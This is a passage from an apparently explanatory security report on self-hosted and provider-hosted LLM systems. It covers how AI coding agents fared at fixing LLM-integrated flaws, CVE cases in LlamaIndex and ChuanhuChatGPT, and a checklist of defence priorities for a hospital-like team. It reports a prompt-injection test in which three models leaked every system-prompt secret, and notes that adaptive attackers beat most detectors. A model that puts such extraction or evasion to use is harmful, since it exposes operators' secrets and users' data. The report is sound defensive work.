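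On average, the combinations fixed 25.8% of the in-the-loop flaws. This was 10.8 percentage points lower than for ecosystem flaws and 15.5 points lower than for conventional ones. (The paper's introduction describes the 10.8-point gap as a comparison with conventional flaws, but its detailed results show that the comparison is with ecosystem flaws.)

The weakest combinations fixed about 7%, and the best, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 54%. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the four models, brought the average down. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between the kinds of flaw might remain.

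Flaws in three categories were especially hard to fix: database queries written by the model, tool calls, and answers that a page displays unsafely. Sixteen of the 20 combinations fixed nothing in at least one of these categories. The categories contain only seven, seven and four flaws, so some of these failures could be due to chance. A combination that fixes a quarter of flaws on average has about a 30% chance of fixing none of four.

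A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every test attack and kept the software's normal functions working. Both conditions are necessary because a patch can meet one and still be useless. Deleting the hospital's database tool, for example, would stop every malicious query, but doctors could no longer ask about patients. Changing nothing would keep the tool working but vulnerable. Among the failed attempts that produced a patch, 72.3% passed one kind of test and failed the other.

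A flaw in LlamaIndex (CVE-2024-12911) let the model write a query that used SQLite, a small database engine, to create files on the server. One AI-generated patch rejected queries containing certain words, so it also blocked harmless queries that used them, for example as a column name. LlamaIndex's developers fixed the flaw by making SQLite block the dangerous action itself, however the query was worded.

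In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, a model's answer could insert a script into the page (CVE-2024-3402). An AI patch made most messages safe, but not those that had been through an earlier formatting step. The developers' fix cleans every message just before the page displays it. In both cases the successful fix was at the sink, the point where the model's output is used, so it covered every route the output could take.

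### Private hosting or a provider's service?

Private hosting can keep prompts and records on machines the organisation controls, and it lets the organisation choose the model and decide when to change it. But the organisation then has to update the inference engine, check model files, configure the network and watch for intruders. Small operators often skip parts of this work, such as setting up certificates and a single login for all services.

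A provider does much of this work for its customers. When DeepSeek fixed the script flaw in its own chat website, its users didn't have to install anything. By contrast, nearly half of the live servers in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' scan were running versions with known remote flaws. The scan doesn't show that providers are safer, because there seem to be no comparable figures for providers, whose internal servers outsiders can't easily examine.

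A hospital that uses a provider sends it prompts, which may contain patient records, and relies on it to protect them and report any breach. One break-in at a provider could also affect many customers. If the hospital hosts the model itself, its staff can inspect the server and preserve evidence after an attack.

Monitoring is only useful if somebody acts on it. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the earliest strong warning was that the gateway had started a command shell, which a program that only routes requests has little reason to do. A small organisation with nobody to respond to such a warning at night might be safer using a model hosted by a good provider, if the law and its contracts allow it to share the data.

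Many of the weaknesses remain whether an organisation hosts its own model or uses a commercial one. A hospital that used a commercial model would still run its own application and databases, and perhaps a gateway. Thieves could steal the hospital's key to the model and use it at the hospital's expense. Prompt injection would also remain a danger. When Deep and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings and no added defence, all three revealed every secret in the system prompt.

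An organisation can also combine the two, as the hospital does by using its own model for patient data and a commercial one for other work. That protects records only if the gateway reliably sends each request to the right model.

### What a small team should do first

Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, argue that organisations with limited resources need to focus on the most serious threats to their own kind of system. For a system like the hospital's, the evidence suggests roughly this order:

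1. **Close public access and replace every default key.** Scans found many public Ollama servers and LiteLLM gateways open to strangers, and fixing this usually needs no new software.
2. **Install urgent security updates quickly, starting with the gateway.** CISA lists three LiteLLM flaws as exploited. It gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix the latest, which is a reasonable outer limit for other organisations.
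3. **Reduce the permissions of the database account and the tools.** In Pedro and colleagues' tests, a read-only account stopped every attack that deleted or changed data.
4. **Stop running code that the model writes, or move it into a sandbox.** This was the most common kind of in-the-loop flaw that Ma and colleagues found.
5. **Block outgoing connections that the servers don't need.** The malware in LiteLLM's October release depended on them.
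6. **Fix the versions of packages and models, and wait a few days before installing routine releases.** A short wait would have avoided that same LiteLLM release. Urgent security updates should not have to wait.
7. **Add prompt rules and detectors last.** They can stop careless attackers, but most of those that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against attackers who adapted.
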